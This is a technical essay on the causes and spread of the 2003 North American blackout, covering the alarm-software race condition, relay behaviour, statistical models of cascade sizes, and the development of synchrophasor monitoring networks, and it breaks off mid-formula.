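None of the three lines was above its emergency rating. The Task Force found that all three had touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. Harding-Chamberlin was loaded to 44% of its rating and would not have sagged dangerously even with no wind to cool it. A tree-trimming crew working nearby saw the contact on Hanna-Juniper. Star-South Canton had already tripped and reconnected twice, at 14:27 and 15:38, probably burning back the branches a little each time.

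These failures were linked, because each lost line pushed more load onto the rest. When Hanna-Juniper tripped, the load on Star-South Canton jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating. The lines also shared a tree-clearing programme. NERC calls their loss a common-mode failure and thinks that if the ground had been properly cleared, the chance of losing all three so close together would have been extremely small. Yet consultants who studied FirstEnergy's tree-clearing for the investigation found that it met normal industry practice, though they thought that practice needed significant improvement everywhere.

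The grid around Cleveland met the N-1 rule until the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05. FirstEnergy then had 30 minutes to meet the rule again, but the Hanna-Juniper line tripped after 26 minutes. So even operators with working alarms, acting within the time the rule allowed, could have lost the second line before they corrected the problem.

### What the neighbours saw

Only part of FirstEnergy's system had failed. It kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility. FirstEnergy's own operators could have found the open breakers by paging through their displays, but they had no reason to look. The control room also lacked a map board, a wall display of the whole network that many other control rooms had. The operators' only warnings came by phone:

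| Time | Caller | Report | FirstEnergy's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | Star-South Canton tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators saw nothing at their end of the line |
| 15:19 | AEP | Relay records confirm the trip | No alarms, so no problem |
| About 15:35 | Two power plants and FirstEnergy's Pennsylvania control centre | Voltage spikes; fault recorders activated | Perhaps a local network fault, or another company's problem |
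| 15:36 | MISO | Losing Hanna-Juniper would overload another line | FirstEnergy says it then discovered the loss of Harding-Chamberlin; investigators found no record of this |
| 15:45 | Tree-trimming crew | A tree has caused a fault on the Eastlake-Juniper line | The screen showed power flowing on that line |
| 15:45 | AEP | Star-South Canton is out and other lines are overloaded | Operators accepted that the line was out |
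| 15:56 | PJM | Sammis-Star is above its emergency limit | Operators could not confirm this and suspected losses at AEP |

FirstEnergy's operators trusted their screens over their callers, partly because some callers gave wrong or outdated information. The tree crew had named the wrong line, and MISO was warning about the possible loss of a line that had tripped four minutes earlier. The lack of alarms also misled people outside FirstEnergy. After the 15:19 call, AEP's staff dismissed their own relay records as a fluke, although the records were correct.

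FirstEnergy's operators also rarely passed on what they heard. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those handling transmission, and they kept separate handwritten logs. A spike reported by one power plant can come from a faulty meter, but a single operator who heard from two plants, a neighbouring utility and another control centre within an hour would have had more reason to doubt the screen.

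FirstEnergy also used a different limit from MISO, PJM and AEP for Sammis-Star, another of its 345 kV lines. It rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure that combines real and reactive power), while the other three used an emergency limit of 1,076 MVA. A flow of 1,100 MVA would have exceeded their emergency limit but reached only 84% of FirstEnergy's. The Task Force could not establish when or why the ratings had diverged.

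At 15:35 AEP saw that the Star-South Canton line was overloaded and asked PJM to arrange 350 MW of transmission loading relief, a procedure that cuts scheduled power sales between regions. Such requests usually take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, and most are for 25 to 50 MW, so staff spent time checking why this one was so large. The line tripped six minutes after the request. The relief would have done little anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers rather than distant buyers.

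### How much load to cut

Disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron would have directly reduced the load on the lines. The Task Force simulated disconnecting 500 and 1,000 MW of load before 15:41. Star-South Canton might still have tripped, since a tree was already touching it, but in the simulations a cut on this scale kept Sammis-Star from tripping later.

The loss of the 345 kV lines also pushed load onto the 138 kV lines, the first of which sagged and tripped at 15:39. More tripped after the Star-South Canton line was lost, and FirstEnergy needed to cut more load. The investigators calculated that it would have had to cut 1,500 MW, about an eighth of the load on its system that afternoon, to prevent the loss of the Sammis-Star line at 16:05:57. This would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8% to 95.9% of normal and lowered the load on Sammis-Star from 120%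 to 101% of its rating. They concluded that this could have averted the blackout. Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the U.S. energy regulator, put it more firmly in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* (2004), saying that "it would have been a local Ohio problem".

The margin was thin, though. In the simulation the line was still slightly above its rating, and the voltage was less than one percentage point above the 95% that investigators considered the minimum. The finding also assumes that FirstEnergy could have made the cut in time. The shift supervisor told his manager at about 15:45 that they seemed to be losing the system, about 20 minutes before Sammis-Star tripped. FirstEnergy could disconnect only a few of its customers remotely. Its emergency plan was for generation shortages and involved calling out staff to disconnect groups of customers in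 rotation. Nobody tried to shed load, and once Sammis-Star tripped, the cascade spread too fast for anyone to stop it.

### The fault in the alarm software

GE Energy took about eight weeks to find out why the alarm process had stalled. Mike Unum, one of its managers, described the fault in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). It was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. A coding mistake allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at once. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

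Suppose, for example, that each entry in a list of alarms gives the position of the next entry to read, and that the list starts at slot 4. Two processes are each adding an alarm to the front, and both find that slot 5 is free. The first writes its alarm there with a pointer to slot 4 and makes slot 5 the new start of the list. The second then looks up the start of the list, finds slot 5, and overwrites the entry there with its own alarm and a pointer to slot 5. The entry now points to itself, so any program reading the list will loop forever. If the second process had looked for a free slot a moment later, it would have used slot 6 and avoided the error. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes one process wait until the other has finished.

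The window for this error in the XA/21 lasted only milliseconds. The alarm software had about a million lines of code, and GE's engineers reproduced the failure only after they inserted delays while feeding in alarms. GE sent a correction to more than 100 utilities.

Unum doubted that more testing would have found the fault, since the software had run for over three million hours without triggering it. At one failure in three million hours, a year of continuous running has about a 0.3% chance of producing the fault, so ordinary testing would probably have missed it. But GE eventually reproduced it by deliberately disturbing the timing, which testers can do before a product ships. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, told The Register that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on building reliable software. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research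 Institute thought that some faults would always escape, and that people should be suspicious of a system that behaves abnormally well. A utility can follow Kropp's advice without knowing anything about the code, and a timer on the alarms would have been one way to do it.

### Whether the software caused the blackout

NERC lists nine causes of the blackout, all of them things that people or organisations decided or failed to do. It rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" or "a tree contacted a power line". Five of the causes concern FirstEnergy's control room, which had no means of detecting an alarm failure, no procedure for computer staff to report one, no full test after a restart, no overview display and no regular contingency analysis. Another is the failure to control trees. The other three are MISO's outdated information, the missing line data in its state estimator,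 and the lack of a procedure for MISO and PJM to deal with an overload near their common boundary. NERC describes each cause as necessary for the blackout and all of them together as sufficient.

That claim is too strong if taken literally. Three of the five control-room causes matter only when the alarms fail. FirstEnergy probably had most of these weaknesses on many earlier days, and no blackout followed. Without the race condition, an alarm would have sounded at 15:05, an hour before the cascade. NERC also makes a weaker claim, that removing any one cause "could have" broken the chain. By that standard, the software fault belongs on the list too.

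It is much less clear that the operators would have used the hour well. They had never practised for an emergency of this kind, they did not run contingency analysis after losing the Eastlake generator, and they had no quick way to shed 1,500 MW. MISO's operators missed breaker alarms that were working. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, though not in this way, and one employee told investigators that the failure did not surprise him. The company therefore had good reason to install a warning for when the alarms stopped working.

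MISO's failure is the best evidence for NERC's view. The reliability coordinator lost its main tools for nearly four hours because data was unlinked and someone forgot to switch a trigger back on, not because of a hidden software fault. Correcting the XA/21 would not have prevented this. The race condition stopped FirstEnergy's alarms at 14:14, but organisational failures are the reason they stayed off for the rest of the afternoon without anyone finding out in time. Organisational failures are also easier to correct in advance, because the next silent failure will probably have a different technical cause.

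NERC had a stake in the findings, however, because it had written the industry's operating rules and, as the Task Force observed, was not structurally independent of the companies it represented. The Task Force counted both ambiguities in NERC's standards and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own voltage problems among the causes of the blackout. NERC put the voltage problems in a separate list of "other deficiencies", along with its own compliance programme's failure to find violations beforehand.

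### New requirements for control rooms

In February 2004 NERC ordered FirstEnergy and MISO to correct the main faults by June 30. FirstEnergy had to install all known corrections for the XA/21 until it could replace the system, and to run a full contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes. It also had to be able to cut 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order. MISO had to give its operators a live view of which lines were in service, with alarms for the loss of critical ones, and run its state estimator and contingency analysis reliably at least every ten minutes. NERC also required operators throughout the industry to have at least five days of emergency training a year.

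The Task Force supported these orders and added its own recommendations, several of which addressed the gap between computer staff and operators. It wanted FirstEnergy and MISO to ensure that computer staff never changed the effectiveness of a monitoring tool without the operators' knowledge and consent. It also recommended that utilities monitor the health of the computers as well as the grid, that they train both groups to recognise abnormal behaviour in automated systems, and that independent testers certify energy management systems and SCADA every year.

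The Task Force proposed standing hotlines between companies, so that one warning would reach everyone at once, and asked companies to share information about unplanned outages faster, within about 15 minutes. FirstEnergy never declared an emergency on August 14, and the Task Force also asked for common definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions.

NERC could issue such orders in 2004, but it could not punish a company that ignored them, because its standards were voluntary. The first of the Task Force's 46 recommendations was therefore to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. The U.S. Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

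## How the 2003 blackout spread, and whether large blackouts can be prevented

At 16:05:57 on August 14, 2003, a relay tripped the Sammis-Star line, the last 345 kV path from southeastern into northern Ohio. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, and the relay responded as it would to a distant short circuit, although the line had none. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force put the demand in the affected area at 61,800 MW and the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Some places had no power for four days.

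### How an overload resembles a fault

A distance relay measures the ratio of voltage to current, called the apparent impedance. The further away a short circuit is, the higher the ratio. The relay has three zones. The first covers about 80% of the line, and the relay trips the line at once for a fault there. The second reaches slightly past the far end, and the relay waits briefly so that relays closer to the fault can act first. The third reaches well beyond the line as a backup in case a relay or breaker elsewhere fails, and the relay waits one or two seconds before tripping.

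Ordinary load has an apparent impedance too. For a power flow S at voltage V, it is

Z = V² / S

A 345 kV line carrying 800 megavolt-amperes (MVA) at full voltage has an apparent impedance of about 149 ohms. Doubling the flow to 1,600 MVA halves this to 74 ohms. If the voltage also drops to 90% of normal, the impedance falls to 60 ohms, roughly what the relay would measure for a short circuit 160 km down the line.

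A relay set to trip below 88 ohms would open this line, and one set to 55 ohms would leave it closed. Those were the settings on some 345 kV lines in Michigan before and after the blackout. (Real relays also consider the phase angle between voltage and current, which is larger for a fault than for most loads. Reactive power increases that angle, and the reactive flow on Sammis-Star was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day.)

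Like the backup relays at Beck in 1965, the Sammis-Star relay worked as designed, but its long reach also took in heavy load.

### From Ohio to New York in five minutes

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star trips |
| 16:08:59 to 16:09:06 | Two more 345 kV lines trip in Ohio; flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumps from 200 to 2,300 MW |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:38 | Lines across Michigan trip and cut Detroit off from the west |
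| 16:10:38.6 | The last 345 kV line between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania trips; flow from Ontario into Michigan surges to 3,700 MW |
| 16:10:40 | Toledo and Cleveland separate from Detroit; the flow at the Ontario border reverses |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:10:46 to 16:11:58 | The northeastern island breaks up, and most of Ontario and eastern New York lose power |

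For the first few minutes, the grid settled after each loss and power shifted to other routes. This ended when the Michigan lines tripped. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could then draw outside power only by a long loop through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and generators began to fall out of step. The surge along the loop brought high current and low voltage, so the readings at relays along it resembled those of a fault.

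Third-zone relays, or second-zone relays with similar reach, tripped thirteen more lines between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6. The Task Force concluded that these relays greatly expanded the blackout and sped it up, but did not cause it. Without these trips, the overloaded lines would have stayed in service, perhaps for 20 to 30 minutes, until they sagged into something. One Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating.

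The Task Force thought that 15 minutes to an hour of slow deterioration might have given someone enough time to recognise the problem and shed load. One reason to doubt this is that FirstEnergy's operators had just let an hour pass without doing so. But MISO's monitoring tools had just come back into full operation, which might have made the problem easier to recognise.

Automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage would not have needed the operators' help, but northeastern Ohio had no such scheme. In the investigators' model, one might have acted by 16:09:06, when voltage on one of the lines was down to 80%. NERC says the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop after the Sammis-Star line tripped, but it is referring to the protection installed at the time.

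### Where the cascade stopped

Relays also contained the blackout. At 16:10:39 they opened two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 285 and 333 km long. A longer line has a higher impedance, so its relays respond to a wider range of readings and a surge is more likely to trip the line. Further trips over the next six seconds split the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid without an operator ordering it. To the south and west, most customers kept their power, and frequency rose to 60.3 Hz because about 3,700 MW of generation there no longer had customers to supply.

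The swings also weakened with distance, and the dense high-voltage networks of PJM and AEP absorbed them better than the sparse ones in western Ohio and Michigan. Québec is linked to its neighbours by direct current, which passes on frequency swings much less readily, and nearly all of the province was unaffected.

Inside the northeastern island, each fragment's outcome depended mainly on whether it had enough generation. New England had been exporting about 600 MW to New York, so it had a small surplus when it broke away with Canada's Maritime Provinces. Most of that area kept power, although operators later disconnected about 500 MW by hand to hold up the voltage. In western New York, hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence kept supplying about 5,700 MW of demand. Operators used this still-powered area to restore service in New York and Ontario.

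Under-frequency load shedding disconnected about 25,600 MW across the region, counting the Task Force's MVA figures as MW. It helped to stabilise New England and western New York but failed in eastern New York, where it cut 7,115 MW. Consolidated Edison shed more than 40% of its load and still blacked out. The power swings were so severe that the system might have collapsed even if load and generation had matched exactly.

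Generator shutdowns made the blackout worse. About 84% of the generators that shut down during the cascade did so after the islands had formed, often while load shedding was under way. Many had protection settings that nobody had coordinated with the load-shedding thresholds. If an island sheds 30% of its load and then loses 30% of its generation, it has blacked out many customers and is as short of power as before. The Task Force could not fully explain the shutdowns, because owners gave no useful information about the cause for 40% of the generators.

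A split can also separate generation from the load it serves. At 16:10:50 relays cut most of Ontario off from 2,300 MW of its own hydroelectric capacity, which stayed connected to western New York. The frequency in western New York rose to 63.4 Hz, high enough to trip several nuclear units. Ontario shed 3,000 MW of load and then another 4,800 MW, but its frequency still fell to 56 Hz and it lost 22,500 MW of load.

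The investigators also simulated special protection schemes that would have deliberately separated regions before the surge reached them. They advised against these schemes because separation could itself cause damaging swings, and because no event that afternoon would have given a usable trigger in time. One existing scheme was meant to respond to the loss of a line between New England and the Maritimes, but the surge set it off while the line was intact, tripping 380 MW of generation.

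In the western grid, by contrast, engineers had chosen in advance where the grid should split after certain losses. The scheme for one such split was out of service in August 1996, when a cascade cut off more than 28,000 MW of load. The Task Force says the scheme would have kept the loss below 7,200 MW.

### New limits for backup relays

In February 2004 NERC told transmission owners to check every third-zone relay on lines of 230 kV and above by the end of September, and to make sure that none would trip on load alone, even in an extreme emergency. The Task Force wanted the review to also cover important 115 kV and 138 kV lines, and second-zone relays with settings like those in Michigan.

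According to NERC's *Beyond Zone 3 EHV Report*, owners examined 11,499 line ends on the extra-high-voltage grid and found that 2,530, or 22%, did not meet the criteria, so the relays in Ohio and Michigan were not unusual. Owners asked for technical exceptions in 270 cases and were correcting most of the rest by changing settings, disabling functions or replacing equipment.

NERC's *Protection System Review Program* requires protective relays to tolerate a 150% overload, so some had to be made less sensitive. This improves security (not tripping needlessly) but may reduce dependability (tripping when needed), since a relay with a shorter reach may miss a distant fault that another relay has failed to clear. The limits became mandatory in the U.S. nearly seven years after the blackout, when FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved a standard drafted by NERC.

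The rule removes one way the 2003 cascade gained speed. It does less to prevent trips like the later ones between Pennsylvania and New York, where first-zone relays responded immediately to a real surge.

### Hidden failures

The third-zone relays were in working order, but their settings were unsuitable. Some other relays have defects that go unnoticed until a nearby disturbance exposes them. James Thorp, Arun Phadke and colleagues called these defects hidden failures.

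The New York City blackout of July 13, 1977, affected 9 million people. Lightning had taken out several lines, and the resulting surge reached a line whose relay had a bent contact. The relay tripped the line when it should have left it in service. On July 2, 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and tripped correctly, but a relay on a parallel line also responded to the fault and wrongly tripped that line. Two units at a nearby power plant then tripped, and the disturbance eventually cut off power to 2 million people across the West.

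Hidden failures undermine the N-1 rule because they allow a single fault to remove several elements. Suppose a fault exposes the relays of ten neighbouring lines, and each line has a 1% chance of a relay defect that would make it trip. The chance of losing at least one more line is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, far higher than the chance of an unrelated trip. Routine operation does not reveal these defects, so engineers have to look for them by testing complete relay schemes and studying small disturbances in which a relay behaved unexpectedly.

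### When each failure causes almost one more

In the example, a fault causes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 further trips on average. Call this number r. If it stays the same throughout a cascade, the first failure causes r more on average, those cause r² more, and so on. For r below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

At r = 0.1 the expected total is 1.1, so a typical fault causes no others. If high loading raises the chance that each neighbour trips from 1% to 9%, r becomes 0.9 and the expected total is 10. At 9.9% per neighbour, r is 0.99 and the expected total is 100. At r = 1 the expected total is infinite, although the size of the grid limits a real cascade. Mathematicians call this model a branching process.

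The averages come mostly from rare, very long cascades. If the number of trips that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for many independent small chances, the results are:

| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total failures | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that a cascade ends after one or two failures | 56% | 51% |
| Chance of at least 1,000 failures | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

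An operator watching ordinary disturbances would have trouble telling the two grids apart, because most disturbances end quickly on both. Yet the chance of a huge cascade differs by a factor of more than a thousand, so a good record with small faults is weak evidence that a grid is safe from large cascades.

In real cascades, r changes. After losing the Sammis-Star line in 2003, the grid did not lose another 345 kV line for three minutes, but later it lost many within a few seconds. The formula also leaves out how power redistributes, so it cannot identify which line will fail next. But it does explain why a modest loss of margin can matter so much when r is already close to 1.

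### Do grids drift towards their limits?

Researchers including Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and David Newman argued that grids tend to end up near that point. In *Evidence for self-organized criticality in a time series of electric power system blackouts* (2004), these three and a colleague analysed 15 years of North American blackouts. The blackout sizes had a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts were much more common than a bell curve would predict. The Task Force noticed the same pattern in North American outages from 1984 to 1997.

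For large sizes s, their data roughly followed a power law:

P(size > s) ∝ s^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Blackouts above 10,000 MW are about 3 times rarer than those above 1,000 MW at α = 0.5, 10 times rarer at α = 1, and about 32 times rarer at α = 1.5. A branching process with r = 1 gives α = 0.5.

Carreras and colleagues attributed the tail to self-organised criticality, which the physicist Per Bak and colleagues illustrated with a sandpile. As grains fall on a pile one at a time, its slopes steepen until one more grain may set off an avalanche of any size. The avalanche flattens the slope and further grains build it up again, so the pile stays near the critical slope without anyone adjusting it.

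On a grid, growing demand and pressure to cut costs correspond to the falling grains. Companies use up spare capacity until a blackout occurs, engineers reinforce whatever failed, and growing demand then uses up the new margin too. On this view, measures that only suppress small blackouts may fail to reduce the risk of large ones, or may even increase it, because companies that see fewer small failures have less reason to invest and more reason to load their lines heavily.

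Some of this did happen before 2003. According to the Task Force, North America had built no major transmission projects for 10 to 15 years, and utilities had met rising demand by using existing lines more intensively. Special protection schemes can have the same effect, since operators install many of them to send more power over the same lines. But this does not establish that grids settle near a critical point, because a company can use up some of its margin and still stop well short of r = 1.

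The statistical evidence is also indirect. Much of it is that blackouts resemble sandpiles in the distribution of their sizes and in how events relate to earlier ones. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) criticises earlier work for looking mostly at sizes, and also tests the waiting times between blackouts and whether large ones are predictable. It reports that real blackout data can be rescaled, as earthquake data can. This strengthens the analogy, but another mechanism could produce the same patterns.

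*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) proposes that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do, with many small towns and a few enormous cities. When a cascade cuts a city off from its supply, the size of the blackout depends on the city's demand. The paper derives this explanation from the physics of power flow and checks it on synthetic networks and on the German transmission grid. It also objects that models with a tail exponent of α = 0.5 imply an infinite average blackout size, whereas statistical methods that focus on the tail of the data clearly indicate a finite one.

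If the heavy tail in blackout sizes comes from grids drifting toward a critical point, safety measures have to stop companies from using up the margin those measures add. If it comes from the distribution of city sizes, extra margin could make blackouts of every size rarer without much changing the ratio of large to small ones. In that case, splitting the grid so that large cities keep some local generation would be especially valuable. Both explanations predict a heavy tail, so the tail alone can't show which is right.

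Other simulations produce no power law. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) describes several later studies in which blackouts were either very small or engulfed a large part of the grid. Kornbluth and colleagues try to reconcile these results with the power law by varying how much overload lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail during a cascade. If the shape of the distribution depends on such rules, relay settings may affect it too.

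Carreras, Dobson and colleagues ran their simulations with the direct-current approximation, which treats every voltage as normal and ignores reactive power. This lets them simulate thousands of cascades quickly, but it leaves out the low voltage that helped trip the Sammis-Star line. These models are therefore better suited to comparing broad patterns than to estimating the risk on a particular grid.

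### Whether large blackouts have become rarer

In *Large blackouts in North America* (2009), Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar analyzed NERC's records from 1984 to 2006. They found that large blackouts in the United States had not become less frequent, and their data also supported a power law. The lack of a decline counts against the idea that decades of better technology had steadily reduced the risk. It is consistent with critical drift, but also with the simpler explanation that improvements and heavier use of the grid happened to cancel out. The records end before the 2010 relay standard, so they can't be used to judge whether it worked.

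Newer data provide little evidence about the largest blackouts because there are so few of them. The Task Force's review of major North American blackouts includes three in 38 years that cut off 20,000 MW or more of load, in 1965, August 1996 and 2003. If the rate stayed the same and events were independent, the chance of 20 years without another would be e^(−20 × 3/38), or about 21%. If the new rules had halved the rate, the chance would be about 45%. Two decades without such a blackout would therefore favour the view that the rules halved the rate by only about two to one.

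Individual cases give clearer evidence that people can stop a cascade, at least in its early stages. During the disturbance that began in Idaho on July 2, 1996, the grid stayed in precarious balance for only 23 seconds before the next line tripped, and the loss reached 11,850 MW. The next day, similar conditions returned and voltage again began to collapse around Boise, but an operator disconnected some customers by hand and the disturbance went no further.

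## Synchrophasor networks, from 1983 to today

An operator can stop a cascade by hand only if the trouble shows on a screen in time, and SCADA often reports too slowly for that. It usually reports once every 1 to 4 seconds (Follum, 2024, *Phasor Measurement Units (PMU) and Wide Area Monitoring Systems (WAMS)*). It also stamps each reading with the time it arrives, so two readings with the same stamp may come from different moments. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) reports the size and angle of voltage and current 30 to 120 times a second and stamps each report with satellite time. Engineers call each such measurement a synchrophasor and can compare it with others taken at the same instant hundreds of kilometres away.

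### From a waveform to an angle

A PMU samples the voltage wave, often thousands of times a second, and works out the size and timing of the 50 or 60 Hz wave that best fits the samples. Four samples per cycle are enough to show the method. Suppose that samples taken a quarter of a cycle apart are 86.6, −50, −86.6 and 50 kV. Half the difference between the first and third is 86.6, and half the difference between the fourth and second is 50. As the sides of a right-angled triangle, these give a peak of √(86.6² + 50²) = 100 kV and an angle of 30°. The wave is 30° ahead of a reference wave that peaks at the first sample. The size and the angle together make up the phasor. For N samples in one cycle, the general formula is

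X = (√2 / N) Σ xₖ e^(−j2πk/N)

where j is the square root of −1. The √2 converts the peak into the root-mean-square value that engineers normally quote, here 70.7 kV. Real PMUs use a longer stretch of samples, called a window, to suppress noise. A window of six cycles lasts 0.1 seconds at 60 Hz.

Each PMU computes the reference wave from its own clock. The wave is a perfect 60 Hz wave with a peak at the start of every second, so the clocks of all PMUs must be synchronized. One cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds and covers 360°, so a clock error of 1 microsecond shifts the angle by 0.0216°, and an error of 1 millisecond shifts it by 21.6°. Satellite time signals keep the clock error near 1 microsecond.

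If the grid runs at 60.01 Hz, every angle advances by 3.6° a second relative to the 60 Hz reference. This doesn't change the difference in angle between two places if both are measured at the same instant. Measuring them two seconds apart would add an error of 7.2°.

This difference matters because it drives the flow of power. On a line with little resistance,

P = V₁ × V₂ × sin(δ) / X

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, δ is the angle between them and X is the reactance. For a 500 kV path with a reactance of 50 ohms, P is 5,000 MW times the sine of the angle, so 10° corresponds to 868 MW. A clock error of 1 microsecond changes the calculated flow by about 2 MW. With an error of 1 millisecond, an idle line would appear to carry 1,840 MW.

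Now suppose the path consists of two identical lines and one trips. The reactance doubles, and if the path must carry the same power, the angle widens from 10° to about 20°. An operator can see from the angle that the path has weakened without knowing which line tripped. In August 2003, the wider angle could have alerted MISO to the line outages missing from its model. The angle also shows how much margin is left, because power peaks at 90°. Beyond that, the path carries less power as the angle widens, and the two ends fall out of step.

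### From the substation to the control room

*Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area Monitoring and Control*, by Overholt, Uhlen and colleagues, describes how the data travel. A PMU usually reads voltage and current transformers already in the substation and sends its reports to a phasor data concentrator. This computer rejects bad data, groups the rest by time stamp and passes the sets on, often to a second concentrator that serves a whole region. The data then go to an archive and to displays, alarms and state estimators.

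Each step adds delay. A PMU normally stamps a phasor with the time at the middle of its window, so with a six-cycle window the phasor is 50 milliseconds old when the PMU can calculate it. At 30 reports a second, the phasor may wait another 33 milliseconds to be sent. If the network adds 20 milliseconds and the concentrator waits 100 milliseconds for late reports from other substations, the data are about 0.2 seconds old on arrival. A person watching a display would not notice this delay, but an automatic controller may have to allow for it.

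### The western outage of August 1996

Arun Phadke, James Thorp and Mark Adamiak published the measurement technique in 1983. It grew out of work on digital relays, which also needed a fast way to calculate phasors. Phadke's group at Virginia Tech built the first PMUs later that decade, and commercial units followed in the early 1990s, as the GPS constellation that supplies the time signal neared completion. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, was one of the first users. In 1995 the Department of Energy began a project with Bonneville and other western organisations to build a wide-area measurement system.

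On August 10, 1996, the Northwest was sending large amounts of hydroelectric power to California in hot weather. Several lines in Oregon sagged into trees and tripped, the last at 15:42, and about five minutes later generators at McNary Dam began to trip. Power on the lines to California then swung back and forth roughly once every four seconds. The swings grew for more than a minute until the lines opened. The western grid broke into four islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

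Recorders captured the growing swings, and engineers tried to reproduce them in simulation. Dmitry Kosterev, Carson Taylor and William Mittelstadt reported in 1999 that, with the standard planning data, the simulated oscillation died away and the grid survived. They could match the recordings only after changing how the model represented several things, including generator controls, a large direct-current line and customers' motors.

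Small errors in a model can make this much difference because a small change in the damping ratio, ζ, can turn a shrinking swing into a growing one. When ζ is small, each cycle multiplies the size of a swing by about e^(−2πζ). At a damping ratio of 10%, a swing shrinks by almost half in one cycle. At 3% it shrinks by 17%. At −1% it grows by 6.5% per cycle and doubles in 11 cycles, which takes 44 seconds if each cycle lasts four. Operators used simulations to decide how much power they could safely send to California, so the real grid had less margin than they believed.

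SCADA could easily have missed the oscillation. A system that measures a line's flow every four seconds samples a four-second swing at the same point in each cycle, so the readings look steady.

### Building the networks

The 2003 blackout widened demand for synchronised data. Investigators had to align thousands of records timestamped by unsynchronised clocks, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended that regulators require recorders synchronised by GPS. The North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI), funded by the Department of Energy, has been the main forum for this work since 2007.

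Money from the 2009 federal stimulus law, matched by private funds, paid for much of the equipment. Overholt and colleagues count fewer than 500 research-grade PMUs in North America in 2009 and almost 2,000 commercial-grade ones about six years later. Each installation cost $40,000 to $180,000, according to a 2014 federal study cited by Follum, and equipment was typically less than 5% of the total. Communications cost the most, followed by security and labour. Many reliability coordinators struggled to persuade transmission owners to install PMUs voluntarily, and several now require them at new power plants and upgraded substations.

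China and India have each installed more than a thousand PMUs. Smaller networks can still be useful, because engineers can place PMUs where a particular problem will show. An abstract from NASPI's spring meeting (NASPI, 2025) describes how engineers in Korea use 73 PMUs to analyse faults and detect oscillations. Another describes how India's national grid operator tests new wind and solar plants by sending each plant a new output target and watching the response through PMUs. Common problems include oscillations, large overshoots and output that changes at the wrong rate.

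### The oscillation of 11 January 2019

At 03:44 on January 11, 2019, power began to swing across the whole Eastern Interconnection, the synchronous area that covers eastern North America apart from Québec. *EI Oscillation Event* (Fritch, 2019) reports that the oscillation had a frequency of 0.25 Hz and lasted almost 18 minutes. Swings reached 200 MW around Florida and 50 MW around New England.

The source was one steam turbine in Florida. A failed connection to a voltage transformer had given the turbine's controls a false reading. Zhu (2022) explains that the controls responded by closing and reopening the steam valves about every four seconds. That interval happened to match the period of a natural oscillation of the eastern grid, which involves generators in Florida, New England and the Midwest.

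Because the valves cycled at the grid's natural frequency, a small fault was visible over a huge area. A system pushed at its natural frequency responds 1/(2ζ) times as strongly as it would to a steady push of the same strength, where ζ is the damping ratio. That is 5 times as strongly at a damping ratio of 10% and 17 times at 3%. If the valves had cycled once a second, the response of the same natural oscillation would have been only about 7% of its response to a steady push.

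The event showed that PMUs could detect an oscillation across half a continent, but that detection alone was not enough to stop it. Reliability coordinators saw it in their PMU data and alerted each other over a hotline. NERC reports that it ended only when the plant's operator disconnected the unit by hand. IEEE Electrification (2021) concludes that the data existed, but that companies needed to share them better, build tools that used data from the whole interconnection and agree on procedures. NERC's lessons from the event, as PJM (2021) presented them, include using real-time detection and developing shared tools to find the source.

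Some of these tools now exist. The Electric Power Research Institute applied its own program to two oscillations in the territory of Salt River Project, an Arizona utility. In both cases the program correctly identified a battery plant as the source and the plant's power control as the cause. It did not require data on which lines were in service. Two events analysed by the tool's developer do not establish how often it would identify the wrong plant.

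### Correcting models and estimating the state

Comparing recordings with simulations, as engineers did in 1996, has also become routine. After a disturbance, engineers feed the voltage and frequency recorded at a power plant into a model of that plant and check whether the simulated output matches the real output. This tests the model without taking the plant out of service. ISO New England, the regional grid operator, has software that automatically detects disturbances, runs the comparison and emails the results if a model performs badly. Overholt and colleagues report that PMU data and tools have cut the time, effort and cost of such analysis by as much as 75% in some projects.

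PMUs also make state estimation simpler. A conventional estimator has to infer voltage angles from power flows, which depend on them through sines and cosines, so it improves a guess step by step and may never settle on an answer. PMUs measure the angles directly. With voltages and currents as phasors, every measurement is a linear function of the state x, so z = Hx plus measurement error, and the best fit is

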